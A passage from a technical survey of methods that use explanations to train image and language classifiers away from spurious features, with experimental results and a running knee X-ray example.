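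Gradient penalties more than double the memory needed for training, because they require taking the gradient of a gradient. Contextual decomposition avoids this problem, but it needs its own rules for each type of layer. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019), which proposed a rival penalty, points out that this requirement may rule out some designs, including attention-based networks such as modern language models.

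The target for β can be nonzero. Rieger and colleagues trained models to predict which defendants would reoffend, and found that 47% of black defendants who did not reoffend were wrongly classed as high-risk, compared with 22% of white defendants. Hiding race from the model hardly helped (44% and 23%), because other features, such as age, are distributed differently in the two groups. They then used the penalty to increase the influence of race and its interactions, rather than remove it, so that the model could learn these differences. The rates fell to 39% and 20%, and overall accuracy rose slightly, from 67.8% to 68.8%.

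Penalties can also constrain the effect of training examples. In *Right for Better Reasons*, Shao, Skryagin and colleagues (2021) argue that input gradients treat the model as fixed, although the penalty is meant to change it. They use influence functions in the constraint instead. This corrected classifiers in considerably less training time than input gradients and produced better explanations afterwards.

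*Influence Tuning* (2021) applies a related idea to text. In its synthetic task, the correct label depends on whether the main verb ends in "-ing", while the first word, "the" or "a", is a spurious feature. For a given sentence, the method compares the influence of training sentences that start with the same word with the influence of those that do not. If the two differ, the model may be using the first word. Fine-tuning then alternates between ordinary steps on the labels and steps that reduce this difference.

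### Boxes, yes-no answers and the cost of annotation

Marking every irrelevant pixel takes a lot of work, especially if only a radiologist can do it. Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, tested whether rough boxes around the relevant object would do. Their energy loss uses the share of positive attribution that falls inside the box:

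E = (positive attribution inside the box) / (all positive attribution), with a penalty of −E

If 30 units of attribution fall on a bird and 70 on the forest behind it, E is 0.3, and training is meant to raise it. The energy loss does not depend on how the attribution is distributed inside the box. An older loss, L1, favors even attribution throughout the box, so it rewards a network for using the background that any rectangle includes. When the researchers enlarged the training boxes by up to 50%, results with the energy loss hardly changed, while results with L1 became markedly worse.

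The main test of accuracy used Waterbirds-100, a set of composite pictures of birds. Every waterbird in the training images has a water background, and every landbird has a land background. In the test images, each kind of bird is equally likely to appear on either. Accuracy was lowest for waterbirds on land. With bounding boxes on a random 1% of the training images, the energy loss raised accuracy on this group from 43.4% to 56.1%, and overall accuracy from 68.7% to 71.2%. The L1 loss raised accuracy to 51.1% on this group and 69.5% overall. Even with the energy loss, the network still misclassified almost half of the waterbirds on land.

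Rao and colleagues also used photographs of everyday scenes, where the training and test data came from the same source. Boxes on 25 images raised the share of attribution inside the boxes by up to 23 percentage points, with a loss of 0.3 points in the F1 score. Some networks became more accurate and better focused, but accuracy generally fell slightly as focus improved. This drop is expected because the background also predicts the label in the test data, but a developer who looked only at ordinary test accuracy might conclude that the repair had failed.

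Answering a yes-or-no question takes an annotator even less work than drawing a box. In *Effective Guidance for Model Attention with Simple Yes-no Annotations*, Lee, Payani and Chau (2024) showed people a trained network's heat maps and asked, "Is the strong highlight mainly on the bird?" Two people judged each image, and the researchers discarded images on which they disagreed. For a "yes", the penalty is Σ M′(1 − M), where M is the original heat map and M′ is the current one, so it grows when attribution leaves the approved area. For a "no", it is Σ M′M, which grows when attribution stays in the rejected area.

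The experiments used a milder version of Waterbirds, in which 240 of the 4,795 training images don't have the usual background for the type of bird shown. The results in the table are averages over five runs, except those for the original network.

| Training | What annotators supply | Worst-group accuracy | Mean of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | Labels only | 28.4% | 72.1% |
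| More training with the ordinary loss | Labels only | 22.5% | 70.2% |
| Gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues | A map of irrelevant pixels | 54.0% | 82.3% |
| Penalty using boxes | A box around the bird | 66.4% | 85.9% |
| Penalty using yes-no answers | One answer about each heat map | 72.3% | 85.2% |

If anything, the comparison was unfair to the yes-no method, because its answers came from online workers, while the maps and boxes came from the data set's own exact records. With answers for only 500 images, worst-group accuracy was still 69.7%. When Lee and colleagues also reused the judged heat maps to fine-tune five networks of a newer design, average worst-group accuracy rose from 66.2% to 76.7%.

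Approved heat maps mattered more than rejected ones. Worst-group accuracy was 67.4% with only the "yes" penalty and 46.6% with only the "no" penalty. A likely reason is that a "yes" rules out everything except the bird, while a "no" rules out only one area, so the network can still rely on another wrong one. This suggests the method would work less well on a network with few good heat maps to approve.

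Boxes also work poorly when the relevant and irrelevant parts of an image are close together. Lee and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise smiles from photographs in which almost everyone with black hair smiled and almost everyone with blond hair did not. A box around the eyes and mouth also includes the cheeks, where hair often falls. The box penalty only raised worst-group accuracy from 32.6% to 33.3%, while yes-no answers raised it to 83.3%.

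### Correcting explanations between training rounds

Annotators can also correct the model as it learns, instead of doing all their work before the repair begins. *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (2018) adds explanations to active learning, in which a model repeatedly selects an example for a person to label. The person sees the model's prediction and an explanation of it. If both are correct, the person corrects nothing. If the prediction is wrong, the person gives the correct label. If the prediction is correct but the explanation is wrong, the person marks the parts that should not have affected the prediction. The model then trains on the response and selects another example.

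The third case distinguishes this loop from ordinary active learning, because a radiologist can object to a highlighted tag even when the network's diagnosis is correct.

The system turns her objection into new training examples. It copies the radiograph, keeps the label and replaces the marked part with random values, a chosen alternative or the values from the same part of another example in the same class. The third option would do little for the knee network, because 95% of the arthritic radiographs carry a tag, so most replacements would contain one too. *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (2020) uses the same loop and adds that, if the model has gradients, the objection can be built into Ross and colleagues' penalty instead. Altered copies also work for models without gradients, such as decision trees, but someone has to decide which alterations are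 sensible.

*Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* recommends hiding explanations for the first few rounds, because a model that has barely begun to learn can produce arbitrarily bad ones, and correcting them wastes the annotator's time. A more serious limit is that people can only correct what an explanation shows them. Adebayo and colleagues found that heat maps never clearly revealed a blurred background, so a radiologist reviewing them would have nothing to correct.

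### Fine-tuning a language model to explain its answers

Language models allow a different approach that needs no attributions. *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues* (Ludan, Meng et al., 2023) fine-tunes models to write a short explanation before giving the label. For example, given the premise "Children smiling and waving at camera" and asked whether it implies that children are present, the model learns to write that the children must be present to be seen smiling, and then "True". The loss is the usual one for language models, applied to the explanation followed by the label: −log P(explanation | input) − log P(label | input, explanation). This method doesn't require anyone to identify a spurious feature or mark anything irrelevant. The hope is that learning to write what a person would consider relevant makes the model more likely to use that information.

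The researchers built training sets of 1,000 examples in which one spurious feature perfectly predicted the label. In one version of a task about offensive posts, every offensive post was longer than a certain length and every inoffensive one was shorter. Other features included a present-tense first verb, a plural first noun, and membership in a cluster of similar texts, which a person would struggle to notice. The test data had no such pattern. The table shows the test accuracy of the largest version of GPT-3, a 2020 language model. The results for spurious training data are averaged over the features.

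| Task | Ordinary data, labels only | Ordinary data, with explanations | Spurious data, labels only | Spurious data, with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the more sensible sentence | 97.0% | 95.6% | 91.9% | 91.7% |
| Checking a factual claim | 84.2% | 85.0% | 69.1% | 79.1% |
| Deciding whether one sentence implies another | 91.6% | 89.2% | 71.4% | 84.4% |
| Recognising offensive posts | 79.0% | 75.0% | 67.9% | 70.4% |

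Explanations helped most where the model had relied heavily on the spurious feature. Averaged over the four tasks, the correlation between the feature and the model's answers fell from 0.384 to 0.167. Where the model had mostly ignored the feature, as in the task of choosing the sensible sentence, writing explanations didn't help. Writing explanations also usually reduced accuracy somewhat on ordinary data. When the researchers varied the strength of one spurious feature in the implication task, explanations helped only when its correlation with the label exceeded about 0.8. The hospital tag in the knee example has a correlation of 0.9 with arthritis, but many real spurious features are weaker.

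Explanations also helped smaller models less. When the training data contained spurious cues, explanations improved the smallest GPT-3 model by 1.8 points on average, compared with 6.9 for the largest. Without those cues, the smallest model lost 13.2 points. Ludan and colleagues suggest that small models write poor explanations, which then mislead them. If so, current models should lose less because they write far better explanations than GPT-3, but these experiments cannot confirm that.

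Human explanations are expensive, so Ludan and colleagues also had GPT-3 write them. They showed it ten examples with human explanations, gave it the correct label for each new case, and added each explanation it wrote to the pool. Fine-tuning on these explanations raised accuracy by 8.3 points on factual claims and 10.1 on implication, compared with 10.0 and 13.1 for human explanations. The researchers do not claim that any of these explanations are faithful. Explanations shuffled among examples with the same label still gave about a quarter of the benefit, which raises doubts about why the method works.

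### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, argue that combining two goals in one loss is a mistake. The gradient that improves the label predictions and the gradient that improves the explanation can point in opposite directions, so the network learns slowly or settles on a poor compromise. Their method alternates between the two goals. First it updates the whole network on the labels. Then it blacks out everything in the image except the area an annotator has highlighted, and records the features the network extracts from what is left. It trains one added layer to bring the features of the full image close to these, which filters out the rest of the image.

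They tested this on small data sets, two of them made of simple drawings, and trained 30 networks for each setting. In one test, networks learned to tell cartoon foxes, which have triangular heads, from cartoon cats, which have round ones. The researchers then showed them bare triangles and circles to check whether they had learned the rule. After training on 50 drawings, networks trained only on labels got 58.7% right, networks with the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues 61.6%, and networks trained in two stages 77.2%. With 1,000 drawings, the figures were 84.6%, 82.2% and 91.6%, in the same order. But when nine in ten of those 1,000 drawings belonged to the same class, two-stage training lost its advantage (83.4%, 82.4% and 82.5%).

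Tao and Shokri conclude that the gradient penalty rarely beats training on labels alone. However, most of their tests had no planted spurious feature, which is what the penalty is meant to remove. The two-stage method also did best in their tests with planted coloured or grey squares.

They also compared costs. At the prices they cite, an online worker charges 1.2 cents to label an image and 3.6 cents to draw a box. If each explained image needs both, it costs as much as four labelled images, so explanations save money only if they cut the number of images needed by more than a factor of four. In their experiments, explanations cut the number needed to reach a given accuracy by a factor of at least three and sometimes ten. One hundred explained images would cost $4.80, compared with $3.60 for 300 labelled images and $12 for 1,000. Explanations make the most sense where extra images are hard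 to get, as with a rare disease, although a radiologist's time costs far more than these prices.

Other recent work tries to do without annotators. *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (2025) uses attributions to help create altered images for further training. *From Attribution to Action* (2026), by Hong, Chen and colleagues, trains a second, small network to draw the masks. This "masker" learns to select a compact area of the image that is enough for the classifier to recognise the correct class, when the rest of the image is not. The two networks take turns training, and the classifier learns from the labels plus a penalty for heat maps that differ from the mask.

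The researchers used photographs of five object classes from four collections, training on one collection and testing on each of the others. Their method had the highest accuracy of the five they compared in eight of the twelve pairings. In the other four it did worse than ordinary training, once by 7.6 percentage points. The procedure is fairly complicated and its overall gain was small, with an average accuracy of 65.9% compared with 64.6% for ordinary training.

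The quality of the masks clearly affected accuracy. Hong and colleagues also tried masks from a general-purpose program that outlines objects in pictures. These masks lowered accuracy on six of eight data sets compared with using no explanation penalty, while the learned masks raised it on six.

When the mask is learned, the masker selects whatever area helps the classifier give the correct label. For the knee network, that area could easily be the tag, and the penalty would then reinforce the network's reliance on it. Human annotators are expensive, but they avoid this problem because they know that a tag is irrelevant to arthritis.

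Researchers have also begun to use these penalties to create faults on purpose. *GridVQA-X* (2026), which tests explanation methods for models that answer questions about images, varies the strength of such a penalty to train one kind of model that bases its answers on the correct objects and their positions, and another that relies on planted statistical patterns. Because the researchers know how each model was trained to answer, they can check whether a method's explanations distinguish the two kinds.

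## Whether the explanation causes the gain in accuracy

When training with an explanation penalty improves a network's accuracy on unfamiliar data, developers usually credit three steps: the penalty moves the attributions towards the parts of the input that people consider relevant, the model then relies on those parts, and its predictions hold up better when the data change as a result. Accuracy can also rise when one of these steps fails, because an extra term in the loss changes training in other ways too. Developers can test for this by keeping the penalty but using meaningless masks. If accuracy rises just as much, the content of the masks did not cause the gain.

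### Random cues in visual question answering

In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) ran this test on networks that answer questions about pictures. Such networks often ignore the picture. If most bananas in the training pictures are yellow, a network can answer "yellow" to any question about a banana's colour. Researchers built the VQA-CPv2 data set to expose this problem by giving each type of question a different mix of answers in the training and test data.

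The study examined two penalties from 2019, HINT and SCR, which had raised accuracy on this data set by 8 to 10 percentage points. Both use the gradient of an answer's score with respect to each region of the picture. HINT penalises the network when the gradients rank the regions differently from human attention maps. SCR penalises it when an unimportant region affects the correct answer more than an important one does, or when the region that best supports the correct answer supports a wrong answer even more.

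Shrestha and colleagues repeated the training with three kinds of bad cue. The "irrelevant" cues were one minus the human importance scores, so they directed the network to what people had considered unimportant. The other two were random numbers, either fixed for each picture or redrawn on every pass through the data. The table also gives results for VQAv2, a related data set with the same mix of answers in training and testing. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for HINT and the second for SCR.

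| Training | VQA-CPv2, test | VQA-CPv2, training data | VQAv2, held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.1% | 84.0% | 64.4% |
| Human cues | 48.2% / 49.1% | 73.9% / 75.9% | 61.3% / 61.3% |
| Irrelevant cues | 48.0% / 49.2% | 71.2% / 75.7% | 60.3% / 59.1% |
| Random cues, fixed | 48.1% / 49.1% | 72.0% / 70.0% | 59.5% / 61.4% |
| Random cues, redrawn | 48.1% / 49.2% | 71.9% / 69.6% | 59.4% / 61.5% |
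| Penalty with no cues, on 1% of the data | 48.9% | 78.0% | 62.6% |

The differences in accuracy between networks trained with human, irrelevant and random cues were not statistically significant on the VQA-CPv2 test. The networks also mostly got the same questions right and wrong, with an overlap of about 90% or more.

Human cues had a small effect on the attributions, but that effect made no difference to accuracy. The region with the most influence on a correct answer was among the three most relevant regions 30% of the time with HINT and 20% of the time with SCR. Both figures were higher than with bad cues.

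Shrestha and colleagues explain the gain as regularisation, which means anything in training that stops a model from fitting its training data too closely. They argue that the penalties make the training data harder to fit, which weakens the link the network had learned between a question's wording and its answer. This raises accuracy on VQA-CPv2, where the link is misleading, and lowers it on VQAv2, where the link is still useful. The drops in the last two columns are consistent with this explanation.

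To test it, they designed a penalty that uses no cues, a second loss term that treats every possible answer as wrong. For an answer with correct score y and predicted score p, the two terms together are −y log p − (2 − y) log(1 − p), which is smallest at p = y/2. The penalty therefore discourages confidence even in correct answers. It did as well as the human cues, even when the researchers applied it to only 1% of the training data. The formula does not fully explain why, since halving every score would leave the top answer unchanged. The gain must come from how the penalty alters the course of training, and "forgetting" the link is a hypothesis about that.

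### When human cues do help

These results show that the human cues were unnecessary for the gains on VQA-CPv2, but they leave open whether good cues can help. *VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) combines four uses of human annotations. It trains the network to answer correctly when given only the relevant objects, to be uncertain when given only irrelevant ones, to assign low attributions to irrelevant objects, and to produce attributions that resemble the human importance scores. The table shows out-of-distribution accuracy on three data sets. The first contains computer-generated scenes with exact records of the relevant objects.

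| Training | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 36.8% | 31.8% | 28.8% |
| Labels, with random objects hidden | 39.1% | 31.7% | 29.3% |
| VisFIS with human annotations | 43.8% | 34.9% | 31.2% |
| VisFIS with random annotations | 33.3% | 29.9% | 27.5% |

The content of the annotations clearly mattered here. But random annotations did worse than no annotations, so comparing VisFIS only with its random version would exaggerate the benefit. On CLEVR-XAI, VisFIS beat its random version by 10.5 points and the best method without annotations by 4.7. Most of the earlier penalties that Ying and colleagues tested did not beat training without annotations.

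Two of the four parts of VisFIS use human annotations but not attributions. Training on only the relevant objects, with the rest hidden, raised accuracy on CLEVR-XAI from 36.8% to 40.9% by itself. Matching the attributions to the human scores raised it to 41.6%. The annotations could therefore provide much of the benefit without any explanation of the model, though attributions added something when the researchers combined all four parts.

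Ying and colleagues also examined four million predictions to see whether plausible explanations went with correct answers. When an explanation was faithful, the network answered correctly about 90% of the time if the explanation was highly plausible and about 12.5% of the time if it was highly implausible. When the explanation was unfaithful, plausibility was almost unrelated to accuracy. This is a correlation, but it fits the idea that a penalty helps only when the attributions it changes reflect what the network computes.

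Ying and colleagues tested whether a developer could pick the network that will generalise best from several measures of how well each one uses the relevant objects. In-distribution accuracy alone had a correlation of 0.863 with out-of-distribution accuracy across their networks, and adding the measures lowered the correlation slightly, to 0.852.

Bad data may partly explain the poor results of earlier penalties. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, point out that these networks receive a list of objects that another program has detected in the picture, not the picture itself. In their experiments on GQA, only 30% of training questions came with all the information needed to answer them. The usual method of choosing cues, by position, marked an average of 5.4 objects per question as relevant, but only 2.6 had the right content. A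 network might therefore learn to rely on an object that was marked as relevant but that the detector had mistaken for something else.

Under these usual conditions, three of the four penalties Reich and Schultz tested lowered out-of-distribution accuracy, and the fourth, VisFIS, raised it by 0.9 points. They then added the missing information to the training data, corrected the cues, and tested only on questions whose relevant objects the detector had found. With these changes, all four penalties raised accuracy, by 1.6 to 6.3 points. This is good evidence that accurate cues can help, but the corrections were possible only because GQA records the objects in each picture. On VQA-HAT, which has rough heat maps of where people looked, the same approach gave no consistent benefit.

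Tests can also reward correct answers that don't rely on the relevant objects. In *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA* (Reich and Schultz, 2024), the standard network answered 36% of VQA-CPv2 test questions correctly without relying on the relevant objects, and only 14% correctly while relying on them. A higher score on this test is therefore weak evidence that a network relies on the relevant objects. Reich and Schultz built a stricter test by changing the relevant object and leaving the question alone. For example, if a dog replaces a cat in the data for a picture, the correct answer changes too. Ordinary training gave a score of 16% on this test, and adding the missing visual information to the training data raised it to 64% without changing the mix of answers.

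### Masks and attributions on chest X-rays

Medical experts can often outline the part of an image that matters. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) asked whether training with these outlines as masks improves both attributions and accuracy, as it should if better attributions cause better accuracy.

The first experiment used simple drawings in which the network had to tell one cross from two. The position of a box in a bottom corner revealed the answer in training, but the positions were reversed in the test. The ordinary network learned to use the box and got the test cases exactly backwards. Training with masks around the crosses prevented this, and the networks with better attributions also made better predictions.

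The researchers then used real chest X-rays. In one task, the network had to recognise an enlarged heart in images from two collections. In training, 90% of the healthy patients came from one collection and 90% of the sick patients from the other, and the test data reversed this. The mask was a circle that left out the edges of the image, because earlier networks had used the shoulders to tell hospitals apart. The other task was to recognise pneumonia. There, the diagnosis was linked to the direction in which the X-ray passed through the body, and the masks were boxes around the diseased areas.

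The table gives the AUC, which is the chance that the network scores a randomly chosen sick patient above a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The overlap compares the mask with an equally large area of the highest attributions. It is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover, so 1 is a perfect match.

| Training | Heart: AUC | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap |
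|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Pixels outside the mask shuffled | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

GradMask is another gradient penalty, which uses the difference between the two class scores. ActDiff penalises the difference between the network's activations for the original image and for a copy with the pixels outside the mask shuffled, so it uses no attributions. The adversarial method has a similar aim, but trains a second network to tell the two sets of activations apart.

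Training with masks often improved accuracy, but not by improving the attributions. On pneumonia, GradMask's attributions overlapped most with the masks, yet its predictions were no better than guessing. ActDiff had the best AUC, although its attributions overlapped slightly less than the ordinary network's. On the heart task, shuffling the pixels outside the mask gave the highest AUC without improving the overlap, and its results varied more between runs than those of most other methods.

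Viviano and colleagues repeated the heart task with both classes drawn equally from the two collections. The ordinary network reached 0.93, GradMask 0.94 and ActDiff only 0.63. The collection no longer predicted the disease, so losing that information should not have hurt performance. ActDiff's lower score must therefore have come from the training method itself, either because it discarded useful evidence or because it made the network hard to train.

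The study leaves open the possibility that a network's reasons affect its accuracy. The direction of an X-ray changes the appearance of the whole chest, including the area inside the boxes, so no mask could have removed that cue. The attributions may also have been unfaithful, which would make their overlap with the mask weak evidence of what the network used. The data sets were small and the shifts were extreme. Still, a developer who judged these networks by their heat maps would have chosen the wrong one on pneumonia.

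### Satisfying the penalty without changing the reasons

A penalty acts on an attribution, which is only a summary of what the network computes, so training can change the attribution without changing most of the computation.

Gradient penalties allow this because a gradient measures only the effect of tiny changes in the input. Suppose the tag's input t in the knee network is 1 when the tag is present and 0 when it is absent, and the tag adds 2 to the arthritis score. If its contribution is the straight line 2t, the gradient is 2 everywhere and its square is 4. If the contribution is instead 2/(1 + e^(−20(t − 0.5))), it still rises from almost 0 to almost 2, but nearly all of the rise happens around t = 0.5. The training images are at t = 0 and t = 1, where the gradient is about 0.002 and its square is less than a millionth of the straight line's. The penalty is now almost zero, but pasting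 a tag onto a radiograph would change the diagnosis as much as before.

Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, looked for this kind of failure in text classifiers. They trained a language model to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, with a penalty for attributions that differed from rationales. The attributions came from attention weights, which determine how much each position in a text draws on every other position. Researchers often use the top layer's weights because they take little computation to obtain.

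The penalty substantially increased agreement between the rationales and the attributions it targeted. The researchers measured agreement as the chance that a word in the rationale gets a higher score than a word outside it. For top-layer attention, this rose from 35.6% to 78.6%. They then applied attribution methods that they had not used in training. Attention rollout combines the attention weights of all layers, input × gradient multiplies each input by its gradient, and ALTI and DecompX trace how information from each word moves through the network.

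| Measure | Labels only | Penalty on top-layer attention | Rollout forced to match rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement: top-layer attention | 35.6% | 78.6% | 63.2% |
| Agreement: attention rollout | 27.9% | 27.9% | 89.1% |
| Agreement: input × gradient | 50.7% | 50.6% | 67.6% |
| Agreement: ALTI | 59.0% | 64.5% | 87.9% |
| Agreement: DecompX | 57.5% | 57.8% | 81.3% |
| F1 score: same source as training | 94.4 | 94.3 | 91.1 |
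| F1 score: mean of four other sources | 90.1 | 91.0 | 88.1 |

With the penalty on top-layer attention, ALTI changed somewhat and the others hardly at all. A layer-by-layer check showed that the change was mostly in the top layer. The top layer can change on its own because lower layers have already mixed information between positions. In "The plot drags but the acting is superb", for example, the position for "superb" may already contain information about the plot when it reaches the top layer. The top layer can then put all its attention on "superb", to match the rationale, while the prediction still depends on the whole sentence.

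Accuracy on other sources rose slightly, so something about the penalty helped. Much of the average gain came from having fewer runs that generalised badly. On one collection of film reviews, the F1 score rose from 91.0 to 93.1, but the standard deviation across the 15 ordinary runs was 4.4. A study with only one or two runs of each kind could easily have found a much larger gain, or a loss.

Applying the same penalty to attention rollout barely changed the attributions. Ferreira and colleagues therefore required the explanation loss to stay below a fixed limit, close to the lowest value they could reach by training on that loss alone. With this constraint, all five attribution methods agreed better with the rationales, but accuracy fell on the original source and on all four others. Forcing input × gradient to match the rationales was worse still, lowering the F1 score on one collection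 from 91.0 to 75.8.

This is strong evidence against the usual explanation for gains from this kind of penalty, at least for judging reviews, but weaker evidence against explanation penalties in general. The researchers did not plant a spurious feature, so there may have been little for the penalty to remove. They also derived the training rationales with a heuristic, and a rationale that leaves out useful words trains the model to ignore real evidence. Training a knee network to ignore a tag is much safer than training a text classifier to use only the marked words.

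A second attribution method can reveal that a penalty has failed, but some methods miss the failure. In *GridVQA-X*, widely used explanation methods failed to distinguish networks that use the positions of objects from networks that take a shortcut, such as counting every red square when the question is only about those to the left of a blue circle. Agreement between two such methods would therefore be poor evidence that a repair had worked.

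### Repairs that use no explanations

Even if a penalty does make a network rely on the right features, a developer might get the same result with less effort. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that networks which rely on a spurious feature have often learned the relevant ones too. They trained a network on Waterbirds pictures, 95% of which had a background that matched the type of bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 73.8% on ordinary test pictures and 93.7% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. For a network trained only on pictures with matching backgrounds, the same change raised worst-group accuracy from 38.4% to 94%.

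The fault in these networks is mainly in the last layer, which gives too much weight to the background. The repair keeps the other layers and trains a new last layer on a small data set with equal numbers from each group. For the knee network, the smallest groups in 1,000 radiographs like those at the first hospital would be the 25 arthritic knees without a tag and the 25 healthy knees with one. Taking 25 from each of the four groups gives a balanced set of 100. Kirichenko and colleagues recommend using data the network has not trained on, because reusing the training data works less well.

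On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%. On photographs of faces, where the task was to recognise blond hair and the spurious feature was sex, it rose from 46.9% to 88.3%. It also rose from 65.9% to 74.7% on pairs of sentences and from 55.6% to 70.1% on toxic comments. Average accuracy fell in all four cases, by 0.7 to 4.9 points. The results were similar to those of Group DRO, which trains the whole network with extra weight on the worst-performing groups and needs group labels for all the training data.

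The 92.9% is hard to compare with the 72.3% that Lee and colleagues got on Waterbirds with yes-no answers about heat maps, because their original network had a worst-group accuracy of only 28.4%, a very different starting point. The annotators also supplied different information. For last-layer retraining, they have to label the background of each picture in the balanced set, while for the yes-no method they only judge where the highlights are.

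Someone must also have identified the background as a problem before forming the groups. A heat map could help with that, even if the developer never uses attributions in training. Last-layer retraining is therefore an alternative to explanation penalties, but not to using explanations to find faults.

Retraining the last layer does not always remove the fault, either. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) found that, on medical data, it can improve worst-group accuracy but leaves the network susceptible to spurious correlations. The new layer can only reweight the features that the rest of the network supplies. If one of those features responds to both the joint and the tag, no choice of weight will separate them.

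In 2026, Delzer and Bender ran the most recent direct comparison, testing three explanation-based repairs against last-layer retraining and Group DRO on image classifiers. They made the conditions deliberately hard, with little data and very strong spurious features that were also present in the data used to choose settings. The explanation-based repairs generally did better, and the most consistent one used counterfactual explanations to create new training images.

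This study is the best recent evidence in favour of explanation-based repair, particularly for medicine, where data are often scarce. But it compares complete methods, so it cannot separate the benefit of the explanations from that of the extra images. Every method except the counterfactual one needed group labels. When Delzer and Bender generated these labels automatically by clustering heat maps with SpRAy, the clustering worked poorly for complex features and very small groups. The shortage of examples from small groups also made it hard to choose settings reliably for any method.

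### Locating a fact and editing it

Explanations of a language model's internals raise a similar problem. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters, to test whether finding where a model stores a fact helps a developer change it.

They located facts with causal tracing. In one example, the model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" at a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the words "The Space Needle" cuts this to 0.001. With the noise still in place, the researchers then restore the original activations in a few neighbouring layers and measure how much of the probability returns. If the probability rises to 0.5, those layers have recovered (0.5 − 0.001)/(0.923 − 0.001), or 54%, of the loss. A high percentage suggests that the layers carry the fact.

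For each of 652 facts, the researchers also tried to make the model give a false answer by editing the weights of one layer at a time. If tracing showed where to edit, edits should have worked best in the layers with the highest tracing scores. In layer 6, the usual place for such edits, the correlation between tracing score and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing score raised this to 94.8%.

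Edits succeeded more than 96% of the time on average in every layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But the result was similar with other editing methods, measures of success, and tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Tracing added at most about three percentage points to the variation explained, mostly in an artificial task designed to resemble tracing.

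Hase and colleagues suggest that the model builds up information over many layers, so an edit in one layer can override what another layer contributes. Tracing could therefore locate a fact correctly and still be a poor guide to where to edit it. Their experiments covered only simple facts in two older models, and they expect that understanding models better will sometimes help with editing. For now, a successful edit is not good evidence that an explanation found the right place, because the edit might have worked just as well elsewhere.

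### What a convincing study would compare

Suppose the engineer has marked the tag in some of her radiographs and wants to know whether an explanation penalty is responsible for any improvement. She would need to train several versions of the network, each from the same starting point and with the same effort spent on choosing settings:

- **No penalty:** further training on the same radiographs for the same length of time.
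- **Tag masks:** the explanation penalty, with the tag marked as irrelevant.
- **Random masks:** the same penalty, with rectangles of the same size in random places.
- **Wrong masks:** the same penalty, with the knee joint marked as irrelevant.
- **Tag masks without attributions:** ordinary training on copies of the radiographs with the tag blanked out or replaced.
- **An equally expensive repair without masks:** last-layer retraining, for example.

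If random masks help as much as tag masks, the likely cause is regularisation. The wrong masks are a stricter test, because a network that stopped using the joint should get much worse at recognising arthritis. If tag masks beat both random and wrong masks, but blanking out the tag works just as well, the annotations were useful but the attributions were unnecessary. Ludan and colleagues tried a similar control with shuffled explanations.

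The last comparison should give each method the same amount of annotators' time rather than the same number of images. If a radiologist takes 30 seconds to outline a tag and 5 seconds to note whether there is one, they can make 120 outlines or 720 notes in an hour. At the first hospital, 720 radiographs would include about 18 from each of the two rare groups, enough for a balanced set of 72. Only an experiment can show whether the 120 outlines would improve accuracy more than that set.

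To check whether the network's reasons changed, the engineer should use at least one attribution method that was not used in training, preferably one that covers the whole network. She should also repeat the direct test of pasting tags onto healthy knees. If the pasted tags still change most of the diagnoses, the repair has failed, even if the heat maps look good.

She should report accuracy on the training data, on new radiographs from the first hospital and on radiographs from the second, over enough runs to show how much the results vary. Shrestha and colleagues argue that a network which truly uses the picture should improve on both training and test data. That standard is too strict for the knee network, which may well do worse at the first hospital once it stops using the tag. Regularisation can cause the same drop in accuracy, so the comparison with random masks has to include results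 from both hospitals.

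## Repairing the training data or the model's concepts

The engineer can also repair her network without putting attributions in the loss. She can change the training data so that the tag appears as often on healthy knees as on arthritic ones. The tag would then not help the network predict arthritis. She could also find where the network's activations represent the tag and remove that information.

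### Adding and removing objects

Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021), in *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, tested a network that recognises objects in everyday photographs. The network detected 86.6% of tennis rackets in pictures with people but only 41.2% in those without. When they hid the people in pictures that contained both, the network's answer about the racket changed 63% of the time. They ran the same test on about 2,700 pairs of objects and found 29 in which hiding one object changed the answer about the other at least 40% of the time. They could not have found all of these from the training data alone, since people and toothbrushes, for example, were almost uncorrelated. A person then decides which patterns are spurious.

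The repair is meant to change the training set so that the spurious object no longer predicts the label. The table shows how the repair would change a set of 200 pictures in which rackets and people usually appear together.

| Picture contains | Original | After the repair | After covering objects at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racket and person | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Racket only | 10 | 90 | 55 |
| Person only | 10 | 90 | 55 |
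| Neither | 90 | 90 | 110 |

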